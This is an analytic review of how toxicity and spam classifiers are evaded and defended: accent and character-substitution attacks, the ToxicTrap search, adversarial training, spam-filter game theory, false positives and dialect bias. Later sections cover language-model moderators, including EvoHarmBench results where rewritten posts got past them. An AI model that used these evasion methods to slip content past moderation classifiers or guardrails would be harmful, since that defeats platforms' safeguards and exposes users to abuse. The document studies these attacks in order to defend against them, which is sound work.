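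Two years later, some of the same researchers defeated this defence. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) combined Microsoft's OCR model with IBM's toxicity classifier and added up to five accents to each comment. They used an evolutionary search to choose the accents and their positions, testing each version on the whole pipeline. The pipeline's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 31.8%, and two accents were enough to bring it below the 50% expected from guessing. The attack made the classifier miss toxic comments and flag harmless ones, and these figures cover both.

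People had little trouble with the accents. Boucher and colleagues showed 12 altered sentences to 194 participants, and at least 80% judged each sentence correctly. About 98% recognised "You are a coward and a fool" as toxic despite its accents. The researchers picked the sentences by hand, but the classifier got half of them wrong.

The researchers recommend deleting the accents before drawing the text. This should stop the attack as they ran it, though their rule covers only 112 of Unicode's 256 combining marks. Letters such as "é" also exist as single characters, which software has to split before it can remove the accent. Some languages also use accents to distinguish words. In Spanish, deleting the tilde turns "año" (year) into "ano" (anus). For such languages, the researchers suggest training the OCR model on altered text instead, but warn that it may then learn to read characters that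 people can't.

### A classifier that reads bytes

Lees and colleagues took another route with the byte-level model that they built for Perspective. A fixed vocabulary decides in advance which letters belong together. Their model makes this decision afresh for each text, in four steps:

1. Divide the text into blocks of one byte, then separately into blocks of two, three and four bytes, and average the embeddings within each block.
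2. At each position, score the four blocks that contain it.
3. Convert the four scores to weights that add up to 1.
4. Add up the four block embeddings, each multiplied by its weight, and pass a shortened sequence of the results to the rest of the network.

For the block of size *b*, with score *s*, the weight is

weight(b) = e^s(b) / (e^s(1) + e^s(2) + e^s(3) + e^s(4))

In "stupid", the blocks that contain the letter "u" are "u", "up", "stu" and "stup". If their scores are 0, 1, 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.08, 0.22, 0.61 and 0.08, so the model represents this position mainly by "stu". If an asterisk replaces the "u", all four blocks change, but the next letter still has "p" and "pid" intact, and the model can learn to give those more weight. An inserted character does more damage because it shifts the boundaries of all later blocks. The model reduces this effect by mixing each byte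 with its neighbours before it forms the blocks.

To test the new model on obfuscation, the researchers replaced between 0% and 50% of the letters in Civil Comments, in steps of 10 points. They chose each substitute at random from a list, so "a" might become "4" or "@", and a vowel might be dropped. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The older Perspective, a custom BERT, a small version of Google's multilingual model mT5 and the new model did about equally well on unaltered text. All got worse as the share of altered letters rose, but the new model was best at every level from 10% to 50%. After further training on comments with 30% of the letters altered, the new model returned to its original AUC of 0.860, while the small mT5 reached 0.845, which was 0.021 below its score on unaltered text.

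The test is easier for the model than real evasion, partly because nobody searched for the substitutions that would hurt the model most. Pruthi and colleagues found that such a search did more damage to BERT and to a character-based model than to a word-based one, because every misspelling gives the first two a different input. This finding conflicts with Gröndahl and colleagues' advice to prefer character-based models.

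Lees and colleagues altered harmless comments as well as toxic ones. If obfuscation lowered every score by 0.3, the order of the comments would stay the same and so would the AUC, but a platform with a threshold of 0.8 would miss most of the abuse. Real attackers disguise only the harmful comments, so the altered scores of those comments should be compared with the normal scores of harmless ones.

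On ordinary English comments, the new model had an AUC of 0.977, slightly below the custom BERT's 0.982 but above the older Perspective's 0.974. Its advantage was in other languages, with the larger of its two versions averaging 0.919 over twelve languages, against 0.840 for the custom BERT. After extra training, it also correctly classified 90.8% of statements in a test of hate expressed through emoji, compared with 87.9% for the best earlier model.

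Jigsaw deployed the larger version in December 2021, but only for ten newly supported languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Polish. English stayed on an older model, though the new one was available as an experimental option. Jigsaw planned to move the remaining languages later. It is therefore unclear how much of Perspective's later resistance to English misspellings came from processing text as bytes.

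### Training on attacks

In Gröndahl and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training, the method behind the robust versions of CLIP, recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the same program altered the training and test messages. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter test at Amazon Web Services. Their attack, ToxicTrap, finds the most important words much as DeepWordBug does, then tries misspellings, look-alike letters and synonyms until the classifier labels the text harmless. The researchers retrained each classifier on altered examples, then ran the whole search again to look for remaining weaknesses.

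They also trained one classifier on five other attacks, including versions of DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler, then tested it against ToxicTrap. The rates below count only texts that the classifier flagged before the attack altered them.

| Classifier | Success before retraining | After training on ToxicTrap | After training on five other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, three classes | 72.2% | 11.2% | 6.1% |
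| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | 99.3% | 60.3% | not reported |
| Wikipedia comments, several labels | 98.8% | 71.7% | not reported |

For tweets, training on the five other attacks protected the classifier better than training on ToxicTrap itself. Bespalov and colleagues suggest that the attacks share patterns, and the attack recipes support this. The version of TextBugger they tested, for example, uses nearly the same letter edits, look-alikes and synonyms as ToxicTrap. The result is good evidence that protection carries over to new combinations of familiar alterations. It does not show that protection extends to a different kind of disguise, such as removing spaces, which none of these attacks uses.

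The gains on Wikipedia comments are much smaller, and the attack success rates exclude the many toxic comments that the classifier misses even when they are unaltered. The toxic-or-not classifier flagged 60% of unaltered toxic comments. If it flagged about the same share after retraining, about 76% of all toxic comments would still pass once ToxicTrap had altered them (the 40% it already missed, plus 60% of the remaining 60%). Longer comments may be harder to protect because they give the attacker more words to change.

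Training on many attacks also made the tweet classifier less accurate on ordinary tweets. Its recall, averaged over the three classes, fell from 0.71 to 0.64, whereas training on ToxicTrap alone raised it slightly, to 0.72. Some of the new errors may come from confusing "hateful" with "offensive", in which case the tweet would still be flagged. Others could come from bad training examples. One of the five attacks changed "More queer lady Templars" to "More curious lady Templars", and adversarial training keeps the original toxic label on the changed sentence, so the classifier may start to flag harmless text.

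Pruthi and colleagues found that adversarial training gave almost no benefit, because the retrained models could not handle misspellings of words that the attack had not altered in training. It may work better on toxic comments, because the same few insults recur and a classifier can learn many of their misspellings. *Evading Toxicity Detection with ASCII-art* (2024) reports that adversarial training made attacks using words drawn out of smaller characters succeed less often, but was less dependable when the drawings used special tokens, the markers that language models reserve for structuring their input.

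### Measures outside the classifier

Adversarial training can also make the attacker's search longer. ToxicTrap tested an average of 48 versions of each tweet on the original classifier and 75 to 78 on the retrained ones. For Wikipedia comments, retraining raised the average from 48 to 104. Someone who had to post every version would soon reach even a generous limit on rejected posts, so adversarial training and a limit on attempts should strengthen each other.

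The evidence that such query limits work is indirect, however, because these experiments measured how many queries an attack used, not what happened when a platform cut it off. An attacker can also avoid the limit by testing on a substitute model, as Gil and colleagues did, or on the same hosted service under a separate account. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian and colleagues developed one rewriting strategy for each group of similar posts, so spammers working together could divide the failed attempts among themselves.

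Using several detectors helps if they make different mistakes. In Yuan and colleagues' collection of altered pornographic advertisements, 35.6% of the images escaped all four detectors, compared with the roughly 19% expected if the detectors' misses had been independent. The detectors therefore missed many of the same images, although the combination was still much better than any one of them.

Combining closely related models helps less. Górski and colleagues averaged the scores of their classifier and a variant trained in nearly the same way. On four outside tests with no added disguises, the pair did no better than the single model on three and worse on the fourth. A more varied combination won a public competition on multilingual toxicity with an AUC of 0.954, compared with 0.937 for the larger version of Lees and colleagues' model. But Lees and colleagues estimate that the winning entry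 had more than five billion parameters, against 268 million for theirs, and consider such combinations impractical for a live service. Running several detectors adds false positives if any one can block a post. Two detectors that each flag a different 2% of harmless posts would together flag 4%.

User reports can catch posts that every classifier misses. The posts in *EvoHarmBench* came from such reports, so readers do recognise and report disguised content. The dataset cannot show what share of disguised posts readers report, or how many people see a post before anyone reports it. Reports are also unlikely to help in a closed community whose members want the content.

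Human reviewers read disguised text well, as the experiment with accents shows, but they need to know which posts to check. A platform could score each post as written and again after restoring the text, and send it to a reviewer if the second score is much higher. A disguised insult that scored 0.05 as written would then go to a reviewer instead of being published immediately. A post about Morón would also be sent for review, but a reviewer could approve it in seconds.

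## Why moderation classifiers have stayed easy to evade

Evasion and many of the defences against it are older than Perspective. By 2004, spammers were adding harmless words to their emails and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. Similar tricks fooled Perspective in 2017 and 2018. There are several competing explanations for why these tricks have kept working.

### A game with no final move

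One explanation is that each side keeps responding to the other, so no classifier stays effective for long. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled this as a game between a spammer and a filter. The spammer gains a fixed amount from each message that gets through and pays for each change to it. The filter's owner gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes. The spammer alters a blocked message only if

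cost of the cheapest change that works < gain from getting through

The filter in their experiments is a naive Bayes classifier, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. The weight of a word is

log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate email)]

A word's weight is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate email. Suppose a message is 3 points over the blocking threshold, and the spammer knows some harmless words with a weight of −0.5. Adding six of them is enough to get the message through, and the spammer will do so if each word costs 1 and getting through is worth 20. A message 12 points over the threshold would need 24 words, so the spammer would lose money by altering it.

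The filter's owner can also calculate the spammer's best move. When a message looks innocent, an adversary-aware filter estimates the probability that a spammer made it by altering more obvious spam, and counts that probability as evidence of spam.

Dalvi and colleagues compared an ordinary spam filter with an adversary-aware one on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the spammer altered them, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 of these altered messages and blocked no legitimate email. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

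In this test, the spammer did not know that the filter had changed. When the two sides kept taking turns, they never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Harmless words that spammers overused became signs of spam, so spammers dropped them. The words then became signs of legitimate email again, and spammers went back to using them.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, objected that the spammer in the model knows everything about the filter but nothing about its defence. They studied spammers who knew much less. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter (a form of logistic regression) on 500,000 emails labelled by Hotmail users, and measured how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

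| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes: words needed (test messages sent) | Maximum entropy: words needed (test messages sent) |
|---|---|---|
| Common in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First harmless words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Most harmless words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

To test words, the spammer first makes a message that the filter only just blocks, then adds one word at a time. A word is useful if adding it gets the message through. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them.

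Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. The attacks based on testing cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by 63% to more than 99%. After retraining on altered messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. However, the altered messages used for retraining and the final test drew on the same word lists. In practice, a filter's owner would have to retrain it faster than spammers could find new words.

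The game between evaders and defenders explains why evasion returns after a repair, but it doesn't explain why old tricks still work. Inverting an image's colours is an old trick, and it got 44% of flagged images past Amazon's service in the 2026 test. The theory also has to account for email, where filtering became good enough for everyday use even though the same game continued.

### Why spam became manageable

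*The War Against Spam*, by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Gmail filtered spam in about 2007. It says Gmail caught the overwhelming majority of spam, but it gives no figures, and the engineers were describing their own employer's product. Besides checking a message's text, Gmail recorded how much spam each internet address and domain had sent, based on its own classifications and users' reports. It immediately marked messages from the worst senders as spam, so even a spammer with perfect wording needed a sender with a good record.

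Gmail also withheld information by not sorting its spam folder by score. Sorting would have helped users find legitimate messages, but spammers with test accounts could have used the order to see how close their messages were to getting through.

Hosted moderation services usually score text without information about the speaker. Perspective worked this way, and anyone could use its scores to test alterations. A platform knows who is posting, so it could combine a service's score with the user's history. This would not stop everyone. Taylor and colleagues report that spammers created thousands of accounts by getting people to solve the puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups, and the advertisers on Tieba and Weibo used stolen accounts. But obtaining accounts adds to the work or expense of sending each message.

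Small costs matter because spam earns little per message. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. Suppose a campaign costs $10 to send and would earn $100 if all its million messages arrived. A filter that stops 95% of them cuts the revenue to $5, so the campaign loses money even though 50,000 messages get through.

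Moderation can use the same approach against gambling advertisements and other commercial spam. It works less well against personal abuse, because someone insulting one person needs to get only one message through and does not have to make a profit. Even an occasional threat may also do serious harm, unlike an occasional spam email.

### The price of catching more

A platform can respond to evasion by lowering its classifier's threshold, but it will then flag more harmless posts. Suppose 1% of a million posts are harmful, and the platform compares two thresholds for the same classifier.

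| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts caught | 9,000 (90%) | 9,700 (97%) |
| Harmful posts missed | 1,000 | 300 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 9,900 (1%) | 49,500 (5%) |
| Share of flagged posts that are harmful | 48% | 16% |

The strict setting catches 700 more harmful posts and flags 39,600 more harmless ones, or about 57 harmless posts for each extra harmful one. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each flagged post, reviewing the extra 40,300 posts takes about 336 hours.

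This is worthwhile only if missing a harmful post is at least 57 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. That may be true of credible threats, but not of mild insults. For email, Dalvi and colleagues assumed the opposite, that blocking a legitimate message was 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as letting spam through. At those three penalties, the ordinary filter missed 94, 124 and 165 unaltered spam messages, respectively.

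The trade-off between missing harmful posts and flagging harmless ones helps explain why platforms tolerate misses close to the threshold, but not why writing "st.upid" lowered a comment's score to 0.02 in 2017. No usable threshold would catch a score that low. The trade-off is also fixed only for a given classifier, and a better one could catch more harmful posts without flagging more harmless ones.

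### Who gets flagged by mistake

The harmless posts that a classifier flags are not a random sample. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, investigated why early classifiers at Jigsaw, where they worked, gave high toxicity scores to statements such as "I am a gay man". In their training data of 127,820 Wikipedia comments, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments in their test set were toxic. If the training data had the same share, then

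P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58

A comment containing the word was about six times as likely to be toxic as an average comment, and the classifier treated the word itself as a sign of abuse.

The researchers added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. To measure the effect, they put 50 identity terms into the same simple sentences and compared each term's false positive rate with the overall rate. The sum of these differences fell by 29%, and overall accuracy barely changed. Adding the same number of random passages did not help. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) later found that Perspective was still biased after being built with this method, though less than the first version.

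Unfamiliar words caused a related problem. The 2017 ConceptNet blog post *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* reports that "Hello, my name is Emily" scored 4% on Perspective and "Hello, my name is Shaniqua" scored 21%. Perspective's team attributed the higher scores of some names to how the model handled words outside its vocabulary. If so, the default score that lowered the ratings of misspelt insults also raised those of greetings with unfamiliar names.

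Dialect can have a similar effect even when a post does not mention any group. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets. They estimated from vocabulary whether each tweet was in African American English or in English typical of white Americans. Among tweets that annotators had not considered offensive, one classifier labelled 46.3% of the African American English tweets "offensive", compared with 9.0% of the white American English tweets. The other classifier's false positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively.

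The makeup of the first collection helps explain the very high figure of 46.3%. Its tweets came from searching Twitter for terms in a hate-speech database, and 77% of them were labelled "offensive", so a classifier trained on them would use that label often. But the gap between dialects was also large in the second collection, where only 27% of tweets were labelled "abusive".

Part of the bias came from the annotators. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, and 42.5% of the answers were "yes". The share fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, if the original labels were too harsh, the classifiers' actual false positive rates were higher than the published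 ones, because some tweets they wrongly flagged were counted as correct.

Later studies found that identity terms remained a problem. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) used Perspective to score text from language models. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of one model's outputs but in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. For a model trained on data that Perspective had been used to filter for toxicity, the word appeared in 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5. One researcher inspected 50 outputs and judged 32% to be false positives and another 34% unclear. As a model produces less abuse, false positives can make up more of what a classifier flags. Hartmann and colleagues also found that commercial services flagged too many reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly or defiant way.

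The harm to users depends on what a platform does with the scores. Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than other comments. If the platform deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, the same bias makes it harder to discuss the subject.

False positives can also lead to more evasion. The interviews with TikTok creators show that some people disguise words because they expect a platform to suppress harmless videos. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, only the spammer alters messages, so an altered word can be a reliable sign of spam. Suppose that a disguised word appears in 1,000 posts, 900 of them harmful. If stricter filtering leads people to use it in another 2,000 harmless posts, only 30% of the posts containing it are harmful, and a platform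 that bans it will block 2,100 harmless posts.

It is unknown how often false positives lead people to evade a classifier, and they do not account for spammers, who would try to evade even a perfectly fair filter. False positives explain why more people look for ways around a classifier and why banning a disguise can do harm, but not why the disguise works.

### Disagreement about what counts as harm

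Another explanation is that moderation classifiers have no agreed target. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, two workers gave the same answer about whether a tweet could offend anyone 76% of the time, and about whether it offended them personally 74% of the time. Much of this agreement could be chance, for which researchers correct with the formula

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

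The values of κ were 0.48 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These values imply that chance alone would have given about 54% and 63% agreement.

Spam filters have an easier target than moderation classifiers. Google defined spam as anything the recipient does not want, so each user can decide whether a message is spam by pressing a button. Taylor and colleagues still found bulk email difficult because some users want it and others do not, but a mail service can solve this by filtering differently for each user. A public comment has many readers, and a platform usually has to make one decision for all of them.

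Disagreement among annotators can make evasion easier. If three of five annotators call a comment toxic, a classifier trained to predict their answers should give it a score of about 0.6. A small change to the comment could then move the score below a threshold of 0.5. Fasching and Lelkes found that companies' policies also differ.

The best-documented attacks, however, use content whose meaning is hardly in dispute. Most people who consider "idiot" an insult would say the same of "idiiot". Disagreement explains many ordinary misses and false positives, but it doesn't explain why a classifier scores two spellings of the same insult so differently.

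### What customers pay for

Companies may also have little commercial reason to make their classifiers robust. Customers can easily compare price, speed and accuracy on ordinary posts, but they have to run their own attacks to measure resistance to evasion. In Lowd and Meek's experiment, a customer who compared two spam filters on ordinary email would have chosen the one that was easier to evade. The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less ordinary spam than the naive Bayes filter, but a spammer who tested words thoroughly needed only nine words to get half of the blocked spam past it, compared with 29 for naive Bayes.

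Making the maximum-entropy filter rely less on individual words forced spammers to use 60% to 100% more words to evade it. Lowd and Meek warned that reducing this reliance further would make the filter less accurate on ordinary email. Robust versions of CLIP and Amazon's experiments with adversarial training involved similar trade-offs, so a company that improves robustness may make its product look worse in a standard comparison.

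Price is a weaker explanation. In Hartmann and colleagues' audit, Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint were free, Amazon charged $0.0001 per 100 characters, Google $0.0005 per 100 characters, and Microsoft $0.40 per 1,000 requests. At those prices, scoring a million comments of 200 characters would cost $200 with Amazon, $400 with Microsoft and $1,000 with Google. A platform could score every comment twice, once as written and once with the spelling restored, for far less than the cost of the 336 hours of extra review in the earlier example. Reviewing the harmless posts that a second check flags would probably cost more than running the check.

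Providers warn customers about errors, but often in general terms. According to ConceptNet, Perspective's users received only a generic warning to review its results manually, and Jigsaw responded to criticism by lowering the scores in its online demonstration without fundamentally changing the model. Hartmann and colleagues found a published model type for only one of the five services they audited. They recommend that providers give better guidance on thresholds and explain their services' limitations more openly.

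Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to publish a report at least once a year that describes their automated moderation and gives indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. The largest platforms must report every six months and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. The duty doesn't extend to companies that only sell classifiers to platforms, and the article does not specifically require tests on altered content. A platform can learn about wrongful removals when users appeal, but someone who posts a disguised insult has no reason to report that it got through. To estimate how much it misses, a platform would have to check a random sample of published posts or run its own attacks on the classifier.

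The evidence for incentives is mostly circumstantial, because it comes from what companies sell and disclose, not from records of what customers asked for. Providers have also done some of the relevant research, including Jigsaw's byte-level model and Amazon's ToxicTrap, although customers do not always get the results promptly. Unlike the game, incentives explain why simple alterations can keep working for years after researchers publish them.

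### Which explanations apply to language models

Language-model moderators avoid some of the technical weaknesses of older classifiers. For example, they do not replace every unknown word with the same placeholder, and they can often interpret misspelled words correctly. Most of the broader reasons why classifiers are easy to evade still apply to them.

The attacker in *EvoHarmBench* still got about 80% of posts past leading models after twelve rounds. Language models also make it easier for attackers to rewrite posts. Account histories and limits on repeated attempts may therefore become more important, because they work even when the classifier doesn't recognise a disguised post. A platform can also keep the moderator's reasons secret, much as Gmail withheld its scores.

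In the tests on disguised Chinese text and on images of text, prompts or training that made models catch more harmful content also made them flag more harmless content. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audited guardrails, the classifiers that screen what goes into and comes out of chatbots, and found that people would not remove 91.3% of the content that the guardrails flagged. That figure is a share of the flagged content, not of all harmless content. When harmful content is rare, even a fairly accurate classifier flags mostly harmless items. In the invented example, 84% of the posts flagged under the strict setting were harmless. But the guardrails also flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans disproportionately often, which the rarity of harmful content cannot explain.

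The evidence on dialect is less direct. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six language models favoured continuations in standard American English even when the text began in African American English. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), at least nine of ten models associated African American English with negative adjectives in scenarios about choosing a neighbour and choosing a roommate. Neither experiment tested the models on moderating posts, so the results give a reason to expect more false positives for this dialect but no estimate of how many.

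Language models change the problem of disagreement more than the other problems. A platform can write its own policy into the model's instructions, including exceptions for reclaimed slurs or for quoting abuse to condemn it, instead of accepting the definition a vendor's annotators used. People will still disagree about the policy, and different models may apply the same wording differently. The platform also takes on more of the testing, because a vendor's published accuracy figures do not show how well the model applies the platform's own policy.
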